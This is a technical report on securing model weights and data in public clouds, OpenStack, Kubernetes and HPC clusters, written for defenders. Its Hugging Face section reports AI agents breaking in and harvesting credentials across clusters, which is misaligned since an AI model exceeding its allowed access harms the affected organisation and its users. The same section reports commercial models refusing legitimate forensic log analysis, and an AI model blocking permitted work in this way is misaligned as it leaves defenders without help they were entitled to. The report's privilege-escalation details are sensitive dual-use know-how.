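The provider may also depend on other companies. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in the second breach, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program, and they gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks has been revoking compromised credentials and strengthening its defences with the security company Palo Alto Networks.

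The software company Notion said the Fireworks breaches had affected some of its customers. Those customers could have lost data even if they had configured everything under their control correctly.

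## Private clouds built on OpenStack

An organisation that runs its own OpenStack cloud does both the provider's job and the customer's. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has run one since 2013. Jetstream2, a US cloud for academic research, uses OpenStack to offer virtual machines with GPUs.

The organisation's staff can inspect the software that enforces the access rules and watch retired disks being shredded, which a public cloud's customers can't do. But they also have to patch the control plane, which became much more work in 2026. By 1 November, OpenStack had published 50 security advisories that year, compared with two in 2025. About a third concerned Ironic, the service that manages physical machines, or its cleaning and installation agent.

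The increase probably reflects more searching for flaws, not worse software. In a conference session listed by OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, Ironic maintainers describe using an AI tool to find hidden flaws. Attackers can use similar tools, so operators probably have less time to patch than before.

Installing the usual updates may not fix every known flaw in an OpenStack cloud. The Linux distribution Debian lists several Swift flaws whose fixes for its stable release are available only from a separate package repository. An operator who doesn't use that repository could wrongly think the system was up to date.

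### Projects, roles and tokens

Keystone, the identity service, groups users and projects into domains, for example one for each university department. A project owns virtual machines, volumes and other resources. A user gets a role on a particular project, such as "reader" on the project that holds patient records.

When a user logs in, Keystone issues a token scoped to one project. The token lists the user's roles in that project and lasts an hour by default. If the user asks Cinder to delete a volume, Cinder checks that the token is valid, that the volume belongs to the same project and that Cinder's own policy allows the role to delete volumes. Each service has a separate policy, so a reviewer has to check what a role permits in each one.

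An application credential lets a program log in without a user's password. The user creates it for one project and can give it fewer roles than they have, an expiry date and a list of permitted requests. It doesn't expire unless the user sets a date. A program using the credential acts as that user, and the credential stops working when the user loses their roles on the project, so a long training run should have its own account.

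### The administrator role

Suppose a university made the head of a laboratory an administrator of the laboratory's project so that she could manage its machines. Under OpenStack's old defaults, many services checked only that her token included the administrator role and ignored which project the token was for, so she could have deleted another laboratory's machines. Mann calls this the "admin-ness problem" in *Rework the yoga secure RBAC community goal*.

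OpenStack's *Consistent and Secure Default RBAC* traces the problem to an early assumption that users would work within one project at a time. Later services also managed physical hosts, networks and storage pools, which don't belong to any one project. According to OpenStack's *Consistent and Secure Policy Defaults*, developers had to either restrict a new feature to system administrators or open it to nearly every user.

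The newer defaults have five roles, which Red Hat lists as admin, service, project manager, project member and project reader. The head of the laboratory can now be a project manager, with no powers outside her project, so fewer people need the admin role. But that role still works across the whole cloud, because the developers dropped their plan for a separate system-wide scope.

Progress has also been uneven. *RBAC 2023.2 Bobcat cycle vPTG discussions summary* (Mann, 2023) reports that seven services had completed the first phase by April 2023. Cyborg, which manages GPUs and other accelerators, still used the old type of policy in 2026, according to OpenStack's *Consistent and Secure RBAC for Cyborg APIs*.

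In an April meeting log from OpenStack (2026), a developer wrote that most services don't support a read-only role covering every project. A security team that wants to check all the virtual machines may therefore need an account that can also delete them. Operators should keep such accounts separate from everyday ones and give the admin role to no other accounts.

### Recent flaws in Keystone

In November 2025, OpenStack's *OSSA-2025-002* described a flaw, CVE-2025-65073, in two Keystone interfaces that check Amazon-style signatures. Swift uses these interfaces for S3-format requests. They accepted requests from callers that hadn't logged in, and the reply to a valid signature could include a working token for the signer.

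Suppose a researcher had sent a partner a signed link to one file of evaluation results. Anyone who had the link and could reach the two interfaces could have used its signature to get the researcher's permissions for the whole project, including its checkpoints. The patch closes both interfaces to callers that haven't logged in, and a matching change keeps Swift's S3-style interface working. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-65073* (2025) lists fixes for releases back to 22.04 but marks three older ones "Ignored".

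OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-015* (May 2026) describes worse flaws. One let any logged-in user become an administrator of the whole cloud, because Keystone used details from the user's own request when deciding whether to allow it. Another let someone with an application credential for one project create Amazon-style credentials for a different project. SCS, a project that develops software for sovereign clouds, calls this a direct threat to tenant isolation in *Multiple Keystone vulnerabilities affecting credential delegation and authorization (OSSA-2026-015)*.

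A third flaw affected people who log in through an outside identity service, such as their university's. Each time they exchanged a token for one with a different scope, the new token received a full lifetime, so they could keep access indefinitely.

The affected versions go back to 2018. EGI (2026), a federation of European research computing sites, told its members to upgrade. The patch explicitly passes the relevant request data to the permission check instead of merging in the whole request. This can break image uploads on clouds with customised policies. For operators whose workflows stop working, OpenStack's *2025.1 Series Release Notes* describes two settings that restore insecure behaviour. Both are off by default and should stay off wherever possible.

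In August, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-037* (2026) reported that a token obtained with an application credential could create long-lived credentials that outlasted the original. A program holding the token could also exchange it for one that worked in the token owner's default project. A compromised training job could therefore have reached files outside its project and kept its access after an operator revoked its credential. The fix blocks both actions, but operators have to install two sets of patches together. The developers were still fixing a related weakness in Amazon-style credentials when they published the advisory.

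None of the three advisories reports an actual attack. Even so, a student's stolen password could have been enough to take over an entire unpatched cloud. An organisation whose weights are too important to lose should keep them on a separate OpenStack installation, with its own Keystone and administrators.

### An encrypted Cinder volume

Cinder can encrypt a virtual machine's disk volume before the data reaches the storage system. The steps are roughly these:

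1. An administrator creates a volume type, which is a template for new volumes. The example in Mirantis' *Enable Cinder volume encryption* uses LUKS, a standard Linux format for encrypted disks, with AES-XTS. Its "front-end" setting makes the compute host do the encryption.
2. A user creates a volume of that type. Cinder generates a key and stores it in Barbican, OpenStack's key management service.
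3. The user attaches the volume to a virtual machine. Nova fetches the key from Barbican and, according to Red Hat's *Encrypting cinder volumes*, stores it on the compute host as a secret in libvirt, the software that manages the virtual machines there.
4. The host uses that key to unlock a second key in the volume's header, which encrypts the data. This is a form of envelope encryption, so a damaged header can make the volume unreadable even if Barbican still has its key.
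5. The host encrypts each block the virtual machine writes and decrypts each block it reads. The virtual machine's own software doesn't need to change.

This stops a disk thief, and a storage administrator who has no access to Barbican or the compute hosts. Several others can still read the data:

- anyone with sufficient permissions inside the virtual machine, including on a Kubernetes cluster running there
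- an administrator of the compute host, who can read the key or the machine's memory
- a project member who may attach the volume and fetch its key
- a cloud administrator, who can grant themselves those permissions
- someone who controls Barbican

OpenStack's *Volume encryption supported by the key manager* recommends managing volume keys with Barbican. Using one fixed key in a configuration file instead would let anyone who copied that file unlock every volume. Barbican also needs protection because it holds the keys. SUSE's *Data at Rest Encryption* describes a database as the default place to store them, with a hardware security module as the alternative. Either way, each volume's key goes to a compute host when someone attaches the volume.

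At a small university, the same three people may run Keystone, Barbican, the compute hosts and the storage. In that case, volume encryption can't protect the patient records from any of them. Giving one of them sole control of Barbican would help little if the others could still log in to the compute hosts.

### Encryption in Swift and Ceph

Many OpenStack clouds store their volumes in Ceph, software that spreads data over the disks of many servers. Ceph can encrypt each disk, and Swift can encrypt each object, but both decrypt the data before it reaches the compute host.

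| System | Where data becomes plaintext | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Cinder volume encryption | Compute host | Barbican, one key per volume |
| Swift object encryption | Swift's proxy server, which receives requests | One root secret, in a configuration file or Barbican |
| Ceph disk encryption | Storage server | Ceph's monitors, the servers that coordinate the system |

Swift uses envelope encryption too. OpenStack's *Hierarchical Keymaster* explains that Swift derives the key that protects each object's data key from the root secret $R$ and the object's path:

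$$K_{\text{object}} = \text{HMAC}_R(\text{account/container/object})$$

Anyone with the root secret and the stored data can decrypt every tenant's objects. OpenStack warns operators not to keep the secret on the disks that hold those objects. OpenStack's *Add support for multiple root encryption secrets* lets operators introduce a new root secret for new data, but they still need the old secret for objects written before the change.

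According to OpenStack's *Object Encryption*, Swift decrypts an object's data and metadata when it handles a read request. Some information on the disks is unencrypted, including account, container and object names, file sizes, content types and the names of custom metadata fields. Swift encrypts the values of custom metadata fields for objects but not for accounts or containers. A thief who knew that a set of files was a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter could calculate the model's parameter count from the file sizes alone.

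Ceph's disk encryption mainly protects data on drives removed from the data center. A program with a valid Ceph key still receives plaintext unless Cinder encrypted the data first.

In 2026, developers found flaws in CephX, Ceph's authentication system. OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium, warned that an attacker with one low-privilege key and access to Ceph's network might forge credentials for more privileged accounts. If Cinder had encrypted the volumes, the attacker could still delete them but could read only ciphertext.

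OpenStack's *OSSN-0108* tells operators to upgrade Ceph, replace every CephX key and then restart or live-migrate each virtual machine. Virtual machines with a directly attached GPU often can't be live-migrated, so operators may have to stop a training job after its next checkpoint to restart the machine.

### Data outside encrypted volumes

Suppose the university group stores its patient records on an encrypted Cinder volume. A training program copies them to the compute host's local disk, which is faster, but the volume's encryption doesn't cover that copy. If someone then takes a snapshot of the virtual machine, Nova may save the unencrypted local disk as an image in Glance, the image service, and anyone who can download that image can read the records.

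Snapshots of an encrypted volume stay encrypted, but local disks need a separate encryption setting. Operators also need to tightly limit who can create and download images, and should make the encrypted volume type the default and hide unencrypted types from projects with sensitive data.

Manila, the service for shared file systems, has separate access rules. If it offers Ceph's own file system directly, tenants' virtual machines receive Ceph keys and can reach the storage network, so OpenStack warns that those tenants could exploit the CephX flaws. Staff from StackHPC and France's IN2P3 computing centre found an earlier leak of Ceph credentials through Manila, according to Pacha Ravi in *OSSN-0087*. Offering the files through an NFS gateway keeps the Ceph keys away from tenants. This may be slower but is probably the better choice for a cloud whose tenants don't trust each other.

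### GPUs and reused machines

With GPU passthrough, a virtual machine directly controls a whole physical GPU. The host's hardware restricts the GPU to that machine's memory, so the GPU shouldn't be able to read another virtual machine's data. But a reset doesn't necessarily overwrite GPU memory, so the next tenant to use the GPU might find the previous tenant's data there.

Ironic gives a tenant an entire physical machine, which removes the risk of an attack by another tenant through a shared host. But Nova then has no host layer where it can encrypt Cinder volumes, so the tenant has to set up encryption in its own operating system. The tenant also has full control of the machine and may be able to change its firmware, the software built into components such as disks and network cards.

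When a tenant leaves, Ironic normally cleans the machine before offering it to anyone else. It starts a small temporary operating system that erases the disks. Some operators choose a faster option that removes only the partition tables and leaves the files recoverable.

Overwriting a 15 TB drive at 3 GB per second takes about 83 minutes, or about 11 accelerator-hours of lost use on a machine with eight accelerators. Many modern drives can instead erase their data in seconds by destroying an internal encryption key. This is safe only if the firmware does it correctly, so operators should test it on each drive model they buy.

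Firmware needs a separate check, because erasing a disk doesn't remove malicious code from a network card. Operators can reinstall approved firmware between tenants and use components that reject unsigned updates. Overwriting 80 GB of GPU memory at 2 TB per second takes 0.04 seconds, so there is little reason to skip it. Operators have to add this step themselves, since Ironic's standard disk erasure doesn't include it.

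The cleaning software can also have flaws. OpenStack lists a security note about Ironic's agent running programs that a tenant controlled. OpenStack's advisory *OSSA-2026-026* (2026) describes how a project manager could reassign records that link a machine to its storage, which could give a different project access to those records. Some of them contain storage passwords, so operators should replace a machine's storage credentials as well as erase its disks before the next tenant arrives.

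## Kubernetes clusters

OpenStack's rules don't apply inside a Kubernetes cluster, which has its own accounts, permissions and store of passwords. A university can therefore lose a dataset through a cluster running on its OpenStack virtual machines, even if it has patched the cloud and encrypted every volume.

### One training job

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model trains it on 1,000 accelerators, eight to a machine. In Kubernetes, each machine is called a node, and the job runs as 125 pods, one on each node. The pods belong to the training team's namespace.

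1. An engineer sends a description of the job to the API server, the program that handles every request to read or change the cluster's configuration. The description names the software to run, the volumes and secrets it needs, and a service account, which is the identity the pods will use.
2. The API server checks who the engineer is, whether their role lets them create jobs in this namespace, and whether the job follows the cluster's rules.
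3. It saves the description in etcd, the cluster's database.
4. Kubernetes creates the pods and chooses a node for each one.
5. On each node, an agent called the kubelet downloads the software, collects the secrets, mounts the volumes and starts the containers.
6. The program reads the tokenised dataset from object storage. Every hour, each pod writes its 112 GB share of a 14 TB checkpoint to a persistent volume, which is storage that outlasts the pod.

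Datasets and checkpoints never pass through the API server or etcd, but the API server controls who can start a pod that mounts a checkpoint.

### The job's credentials

| Credential | What it gives access to | Where it is | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-account token | The API server, with that account's permissions | A file in the container | Nominally about an hour, then renewed |
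| Storage token (a workload identity) | The tokenised dataset | A file in the container | An hour, then renewed |
| Password for the experiment-tracking server | That server | A secret mounted in the container | Until someone changes it |
| Image-pull secret | The private registry that holds the job's software | The kubelet | Until someone changes it |
| The node's cloud identity | Whatever the cloud allows that machine to do | The cloud's metadata service | Hours, then renewed |

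Kubernetes mounts a service-account token in every pod by default, although most training programs never call the API server. Operators can turn this mounting off for a pod or a service account, which gives an attacker one less credential to steal.

By default, the API server has accepted automatically mounted tokens for up to a year instead of an hour, as long as the pod still exists, because some older programs read the token once and never reload it. A copied token could therefore work for as long as a training pod runs, which may be weeks. Operators can turn off this extension once their software reloads tokens. An older kind of token, kept in a secret, never expires, and Kubernetes' *Secrets* advises creating one only if a program can't use the short-lived kind.

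A pod can also prove its identity with a certificate. Kubernetes (2026) made this a stable feature in version 1.37, released on 26 August, but the operator has to run a program that issues and renews the certificates.

A pod may be able to use its node's cloud identity even though nobody assigned it to the job, so this access is easy to overlook. A program on a cloud virtual machine can usually get the machine's credentials from a metadata service at a fixed local address. Unless someone blocks that address, a pod can get them too and use the node's permissions. If nodes can read every storage bucket, any pod that can reach the service can too, even if its own storage token is more limited.

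Operators can block the address with a network rule or use a cloud setting that stops containers from reaching it. Pods that use the node's own network can often bypass both, so the cluster should reject such pods unless there is a good reason to allow them. Before blocking the address, it makes sense to give programs their own workload identities, because some will be relying on the node's.

### Permissions that allow more than their names suggest

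Kubernetes has role-based access control. A role lists allowed operations, such as "get" or "create", on kinds of object, such as pods or secrets. A binding gives the role to a user or service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster. Unlike AWS policies, roles can only allow access, not deny it. If a binding gives an intern too much access, the administrator can't block it with a second rule and has to find and remove the binding.

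Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns about several permissions that are broader than they appear:

| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| List or watch secrets | Reading their contents |
| Create pods, or anything that creates pods | Reading the namespace's secrets, mounting its volumes and acting as any of its service accounts |
| "Get" on a node's proxy interface | Running commands in every pod on that node |
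| Create persistent volumes | Reading the node's own disk |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Possibly weakening its pod security or network rules |
| Bind, escalate or impersonate | Gaining permissions the user doesn't have |

A dashboard that has permission to list Kubernetes secrets but not to "get" them can still read their contents, because the reply to a list request includes every secret in full, not just its name. Kubernetes therefore recommends reserving the list and watch permissions for the most privileged system components.

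Permission to create pods is risky because many people need it and it can expose secrets and volumes. For example, an intern who can start pods in the training namespace but has no permission to read secrets can still start a pod that mounts the experiment-tracking server's password or the volume with the checkpoints, and read either one from inside. Kubernetes checks whether the intern may create the pod but doesn't separately check whether the intern may read everything the pod mounts.

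The simplest way to keep an intern from reading sensitive data is to put it in a different namespace. A developer can also allow only a deployment pipeline to create pods, using reviewed templates. That is safer, but it will annoy researchers who want to start a pod, look at an error and start another one five minutes later. For exploratory work, a namespace with no valuable volumes or secrets is probably better.

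Access to a node's proxy interface is particularly risky because requests made through it bypass both the audit log and the cluster's rules on pods. Monitoring tools have often had this access just to collect measurements. Operators can now replace it with narrower kubelet permissions, which became stable in version 1.36, according to Kubernetes (2026).

Two other problems are harder to spot in a list of roles. Members of the built-in `system:masters` group skip all permission checks, so removing their role bindings doesn't restrict their access. If an administrator deletes a user but leaves the user's role bindings, a new user with the same name gets all the old permissions.

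### Namespaces, node pools and separate clusters

A namespace divides the objects in the API server, but pods from different namespaces can run on the same node, where their containers share one operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware).

If the training team and the evaluation team each use four of a node's eight accelerators, code that breaks out of an evaluation pod's container can reach the training pod's files and secrets on that node. Correct role bindings don't prevent this. A container that runs in "privileged" mode can reach every secret in use on its node without breaking out.

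A node pool is a group of nodes set aside for one team. An attacker who escapes from a container there finds only that team's containers and volumes on the machine. Kubernetes keeps other teams' pods off a node with a mark called a taint, but a pod can override the taint by declaring a toleration for it. People who can declare any toleration can put their pods in another team's pool, so the cluster also needs a rule limiting who may declare each one. The team's own pods need a rule that keeps them inside the pool.

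Node pools still share the API server. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* warns that a skilled attacker who captures a node could use the permissions of its kubelet or other pods to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. The risk is much greater if a helper program that runs on every node to manage storage, networking or monitoring has broad permissions, because the attacker could use them after capturing any node.

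A separate cluster has its own API server and etcd, so permissions granted in it don't extend to other clusters unless someone reuses the credentials there. But the operator has more clusters to patch and monitor, and jobs queued in one can't easily use idle accelerators in another.

The large training job fills all 125 nodes, so giving it its own pool wastes almost no capacity. A team that needs two accelerators for an afternoon would leave six idle on a dedicated machine, so it will be much more tempted to share. A small separate cluster is probably worth the trouble for the university group with patient records, while students who fine-tune public models can manage with namespaces.

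### How Kubernetes stores secrets

A Kubernetes secret is an object that holds a small piece of sensitive data, such as a password or key. When someone displays a secret, its value appears in base64, which writes every three bytes as four printable characters, so `mydata` becomes `bXlkYXRh`. Anyone can decode this without a key, so base64 provides no confidentiality.

By default, the API server writes secrets to etcd in plaintext, according to Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest*. Someone who steals an etcd backup can read every secret in the cluster, unless the disk or the backup is encrypted separately. Some providers change this default. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has encrypted etcd automatically in clusters created after 24 June 2025.

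On other clusters, the operator gives the API server a configuration file with an ordered list of encryption methods. The API server writes data with the first method and can use the others to read older data. One method, `identity`, does not encrypt. If it is listed first, the API server writes data in plaintext even though an encryption configuration exists, so an auditor who only checks that the file exists will miss the problem.

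The Kubernetes encryption configuration file can contain the encryption key. Encrypting with this key protects the data in a stolen etcd backup, but not on a compromised control-plane machine, because the key is on that machine's disk. A key management service keeps the main key off that disk.

The current version of that option, KMS v2, uses envelope encryption with an extra step. Kubernetes' *Using a KMS provider for data encryption* describes how the API server gets a new data key for each write without calling the service each time. It keeps a secret seed $s$ and, for write number $i$, generates a random value $r_i$. A key derivation function, which turns its inputs into an unpredictable key, then gives the data key:

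$$K_i = \text{KDF}(s, r_i)$$

The API server encrypts the object with $K_i$ using AES-GCM. It can store the random value $r_i$ unencrypted beside the ciphertext, because $r_i$ is useless without the seed. The key management service encrypts the seed with a key-encrypting key that it does not share, and etcd stores the seed only in encrypted form. To read the object, the API server needs the plaintext seed and $r_i$ to recompute $K_i$.

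Using a fresh key for each write removes the danger of repeating a nonce under one key. Kubernetes' simpler AES-GCM option uses a single key from the configuration file, and operators have to replace that key every 200,000 writes. This limit is very cautious, since the chance that a random nonce has repeated by then is about $2.5\times10^{-19}$.

KMS v2 is fast because the API server keeps unlocked key material in memory and can use it indefinitely. As a result, the key service's log is less detailed than in the S3 example, where AWS's key service logged each request for a data key. Here one call can unlock the seed for thousands of secrets, so the API server's audit log is needed to record who read which one. Disabling the key-encrypting key doesn't immediately stop a running API server from decrypting secrets with key material it has already unlocked. If the key service is unreachable when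 the API server restarts, the cluster may be unable to read its secrets until the connection returns.

### Rewriting old objects

Turning on encryption affects only the secrets that the API server writes afterward. A password saved last year stays in plaintext in etcd until something rewrites it, and many secrets go unchanged for years. The operator therefore has to rewrite every existing secret once. This used to take a script or a separate program, but Kubernetes 1.37 includes a stable tool for it, enabled by default.

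After the rewrite, the operator should check that it worked and then remove `identity` from the list of methods, so that the API server refuses any secret still in plaintext. Any secret that the rewrite missed will then become unreadable, and programs that depend on it may fail.

Operators also need to rewrite existing objects when the key-encrypting key changes, because only new writes use a new seed and old objects still depend on the old key. The API server checks for a new key about once a minute and can continue using the old one for about three minutes. Before starting the rewrite, Kubernetes recommends waiting those three minutes, plus the time the software that connects to the key service takes to notice the change, plus a margin of at least five minutes. An operator who deletes the old key before rewriting everything may have to delete the unreadable objects from etcd.

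Rewriting Secrets after turning on encryption at rest doesn't remove earlier plaintext copies. Kubermatic's *Data Encryption at Rest* points out that etcd keeps several revisions of an object, so a backup taken soon after the rewrite may still contain a plaintext revision. Backups from before the rewrite will contain plaintext if the cluster had no other encryption. Replacing the passwords is more reliable than trying to find every backup.

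### Weights are not in etcd

None of this encrypts checkpoints, because weights are normally stored on persistent volumes or in object storage, and etcd holds only a record of where a volume is and who has claimed it. Kubernetes limits each secret to 1 MiB, so storing even the 2 TB of final weights as secrets would take about 1.9 million of them. A developer can therefore configure KMS v2 encryption correctly and still have 14 TB of plaintext weights on the same cluster.

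Either the storage driver, which creates and attaches volumes, or the training program must encrypt the data stored on them. Operators usually request encryption from the driver through a storage class, a template for new volumes. On an OpenStack cloud, for example, the storage class can specify an encrypted Cinder volume type. Changing the storage class doesn't encrypt existing volumes, so the operator has to create encrypted ones and copy the data across.

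As on OpenStack, volume encryption doesn't cover a checkpoint that a job first saves to a node's local disk. That disk needs encryption too, and the job should delete the local files when it finishes. Weights packed into a container image are stored in the registry and on the disk of every node that has downloaded the image.

None of this stops the intern who can create pods in the training namespace, since any pod that mounts an encrypted volume gets plaintext.

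### Rules on what may run

Role-based access control can allow an engineer to create pods, but it can't restrict what kind. Admission control can, through checks the API server runs after it authorizes the engineer's request and before it saves the object.

Kubernetes has three standard security levels for pods. "Privileged" has no restrictions. "Baseline" blocks the best-known ways of taking over a node, including privileged mode, direct use of the node's network and mounting the node's files. "Restricted" also requires programs to run as a non-root user and removes nearly all special privileges. An administrator sets the level for each namespace with a label, so anyone with permission to edit that label can loosen the restrictions.

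"Restricted" is a sensible starting point, but some AI jobs won't run under it. Training over InfiniBand, a fast network between nodes, often needs permission to lock large areas of memory, which even "baseline" doesn't allow. A custom rule can grant that one permission only to the training team's service account and only on the team's own nodes. This is better than setting the whole namespace to "privileged", which would lift the restrictions for every pod in it.

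Custom rules can also require software from an approved registry, limit which service accounts an engineer may use, or keep teams out of each other's node pools. These rules used to depend on a webhook, a separate server that the API server calls to check each request. If the webhook is down, the API server either allows or blocks all of these requests. Whoever controls a webhook's settings can also use it to read the objects it checks, including secrets. Kubernetes can now run many of these rules inside the API server. Rules that reject a request have been stable for some time, and InfoQ (2026) reports that rules that modify a request became stable in version 1.36.

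An administrator can still delete a rule. Kubernetes 1.37 has a beta feature that loads rules from files on the control-plane machines. These rules apply from the moment the API server starts, and they can protect other rules from changes. An attacker with a stolen cluster-administrator credential would then need to get into those machines too. Customers may not be able to use this feature on a managed cluster, because the provider runs the control plane.

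### Network policy

By default, every pod in a cluster can connect to every other pod, and Kubernetes doesn't encrypt the traffic. A compromised evaluation pod could therefore try to connect to the experiment-tracking server, or to another team's half-finished model service that has no login.

A network policy lists which connections a pod may make or accept. The usual approach is to block all connections and then allow the ones each job needs. Training pods need to reach each other, the storage service, the tracking server and DNS. They probably don't need the rest of the internet, and blocking it makes stolen data harder to send out.

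Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, in which case the policy has no effect. Operators should test each policy by trying a connection that it ought to block. They should test InfiniBand networks separately, because InfiniBand traffic typically bypasses the software that applies these policies. Separating tenants on InfiniBand requires partitions configured in the network equipment.

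### Container escapes and GPUs

A process that runs as root, the user with full privileges, in an ordinary container also has root's user ID on the node, so it controls the node if it escapes. User namespaces, which Kubernetes (2026) declared stable in version 1.36, map root in the container to an unprivileged user outside it, but each pod has to opt in. The kernel maps file ownership when it mounts a volume, so Kubernetes no longer has to change the ownership of millions of files first. This requires support from the file system, which some network file systems lack.

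User namespaces limit what an escaped program can do, but the pod still shares the node's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can defeat this protection. For tenants that run untrusted code, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends sandboxing each pod and setting strict network policies. One sandbox, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the node, so most of the container's requests don't reach the node's kernel. Another, Kata Containers, gives each pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

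GPUs make gVisor and Kata harder to use, even though sandboxes are most useful when tenants who don't trust each other share a GPU node. gVisor has to pass GPU requests on to the node's real driver, which exposes part of that large and complicated driver to the container. It also supports only certain NVIDIA drivers and GPU models. Kata normally gives a pod one or more whole GPUs. Dividing one GPU among several pods requires extra support from the hardware and its drivers, and fast links between GPUs need additional setup.

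Most Kubernetes clusters with NVIDIA GPUs use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes GPUs available inside containers. Three serious flaws in the toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, its successor CVE-2025-23359, and CVE-2025-23266) let a container reach its host. NVIDIA had fixed all three by version 1.17.8.

On an unpatched node shared by several tenants, any of these flaws could expose one tenant's files, secrets and models to another. Good role bindings and encrypted volumes would not prevent this, because the node already has the data in readable form. Operators should patch the toolkit as urgently as the kernel, and should expect a fourth flaw. Dedicated nodes limit the damage from undiscovered flaws and cause fewer compatibility problems than sandboxes, so they seem the better first choice for valuable weights. Sandboxes are easier to use for work that needs no GPU, such as checking and converting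 files from outsiders.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a worker that processes datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. The disclosure says that the intruder took control of the node running that worker and obtained cloud and cluster credentials there. Over a weekend, the intruder used those credentials to get into several other internal clusters.

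The intruder read a limited set of internal datasets and gained access to several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there), and it checked that its container images and published packages were clean. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any data belonging to partners or customers.

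The company fixed the weakness in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also tightened its admission rules and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The most important missing boundary was probably between the worker and the rest of the company. A program that handles files from strangers is one of the most likely places for an intrusion to start, so its node shouldn't hold credentials that work in another cluster. Running the worker in a separate cluster, with credentials that no other cluster accepts, would have left the intruder with much less to use. Shorter token lifetimes alone would have helped less, because an intruder who stays on a node can collect each new token.

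Hugging Face doesn't say which admission rules it changed. Such rules can keep a worker from starting with dangerous privileges, but they don't cover what it does once it is running, so the faster alerts may be the more useful change.

The investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model on the company's own machines. This took hours instead of days and avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to anyone else. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

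## High-performance computing clusters

On a supercomputer, every compute node usually has the parallel file system mounted before any job starts, so little more than the numeric user ID attached to each process prevents one project's jobs from accessing another's files. A Kubernetes pod, by contrast, can open only the volumes named in its specification.

### A job's path

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model moves its training to a Slurm cluster with the same 1,000 accelerators, eight to a node. An engineer connects to a login node, shared with many other users, over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins. She writes a script that requests 125 nodes and submits it to Slurm. Slurm's controller, which runs on a management server, checks her account, queues the job and later assigns nodes to it. A Slurm program on each node then starts the training software under her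 user ID.

The software reads the dataset from a parallel file system such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale and writes its checkpoints there. When the run ends, the engineer copies the final weights out through a data-transfer node. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues note in *High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223, 2024) that centres often avoid putting an ordinary firewall in front of these nodes because it would slow transfers. They also say that many centres don't back up users' data and some delete old files automatically, so the engineer has to copy any checkpoint she wants to keep.

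A cluster user doesn't request access to individual files. Any process running under her user ID, on any node, can open everything she can open.

### Why clusters trust their users

Supercomputer jobs usually run directly on the hardware, mainly for speed, while public clouds usually separate customers with virtual machines. Processes on different nodes exchange data through MPI, a standard set of message-passing functions. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), which describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory protects its own clusters, notes that MPI software doesn't encrypt messages or check who sent them, and that few people have adopted secure versions. The paper also cites a performance loss of 15% to 40% from the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws.

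Cluster users come from many institutions and may keep their accounts for years. They write and share their own software, so a centre can't easily keep a list of approved programs. *Secure Container-based High Performance Computing Architecture* (2024), a doctoral thesis, says that security at many centres still depends on a high level of trust in users.

In May 2020, intruders broke into high-performance computing centres in Europe. Prout and colleagues report that centres in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and possibly Spain went offline, which interrupted COVID-19 research. EGI's security team said at the time that the intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move from one centre to the next. Many researchers had accounts at several centres and logged in with private key files that never expired. If a researcher kept such a key on one cluster, an intruder there could use it to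 log in to others.

The computing centres had no security boundary between them. Users of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, had to replace their passwords and keys, and many centres have since required a second login factor. With a second factor, a stolen key file is not enough to log in, but an intruder who controls a login node can still misuse users' open sessions.

### File permissions and the root user

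On Unix systems, each file belongs to a user and a group, and the owner sets separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Access lists can set permissions for other named users and groups. A developer can therefore create one group per model and let only that group read the checkpoints.

File owners can weaken security by changing their own permissions. An engineer who opens a checkpoint directory to "everyone" to share it with one colleague may open it to every account on the cluster. MIT Lincoln Laboratory removed that option by modifying the Linux kernel. Users there can share files only through approved project groups, and a "data steward" for each group approves its members. Prout and colleagues accept that some users may find this bureaucratic, but the inconvenience seems justified for model weights.

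File permissions do not stop an intruder who becomes root on a compute node. Guo and colleagues explain in SP 800-223 that the node that mounts a file system usually enforces its access rules. When a node requests a file under user ID 5021, the storage server normally accepts that ID without checking it. Root can start a process under any user ID, so an intruder with root on one node can read everyone's files.

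Root squashing makes the server treat requests from root as if they came from an unprivileged user. This prevents accidents, but an intruder with root can switch to an engineer's user ID.

Lustre has a stronger control called a nodemap, which groups client nodes by network address. For each group, an administrator chooses which directory the nodes can access, whether root keeps its privileges and which user IDs the server accepts. Suppose a university reserves ten nodes for patient records and restricts them to `/patients`, with all other nodes restricted to `/general`. A root user on a general node then can't open the patient directory, even by switching to another user ID.

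This works only if nodes can't fake their addresses, so Lustre can also verify their identity with Kerberos (a login protocol) or a shared key.

| Control | What root on an ordinary compute node can still read |
|---|---|
| Unix permissions and access lists | Every user's files |
| Root squashing | Every user's files, by adopting their IDs |
| Nodemap with restricted directories | Files in its own group's directory, or another group's if it can fake an address |
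| Nodemap with node authentication | Files in its own group's directory |
| Encryption with keys that the node doesn't have | Only ciphertext |

A node running modified Lustre software might still bypass a directory restriction, so the most valuable weights belong on a separate file system.

### MUNGE's shared key

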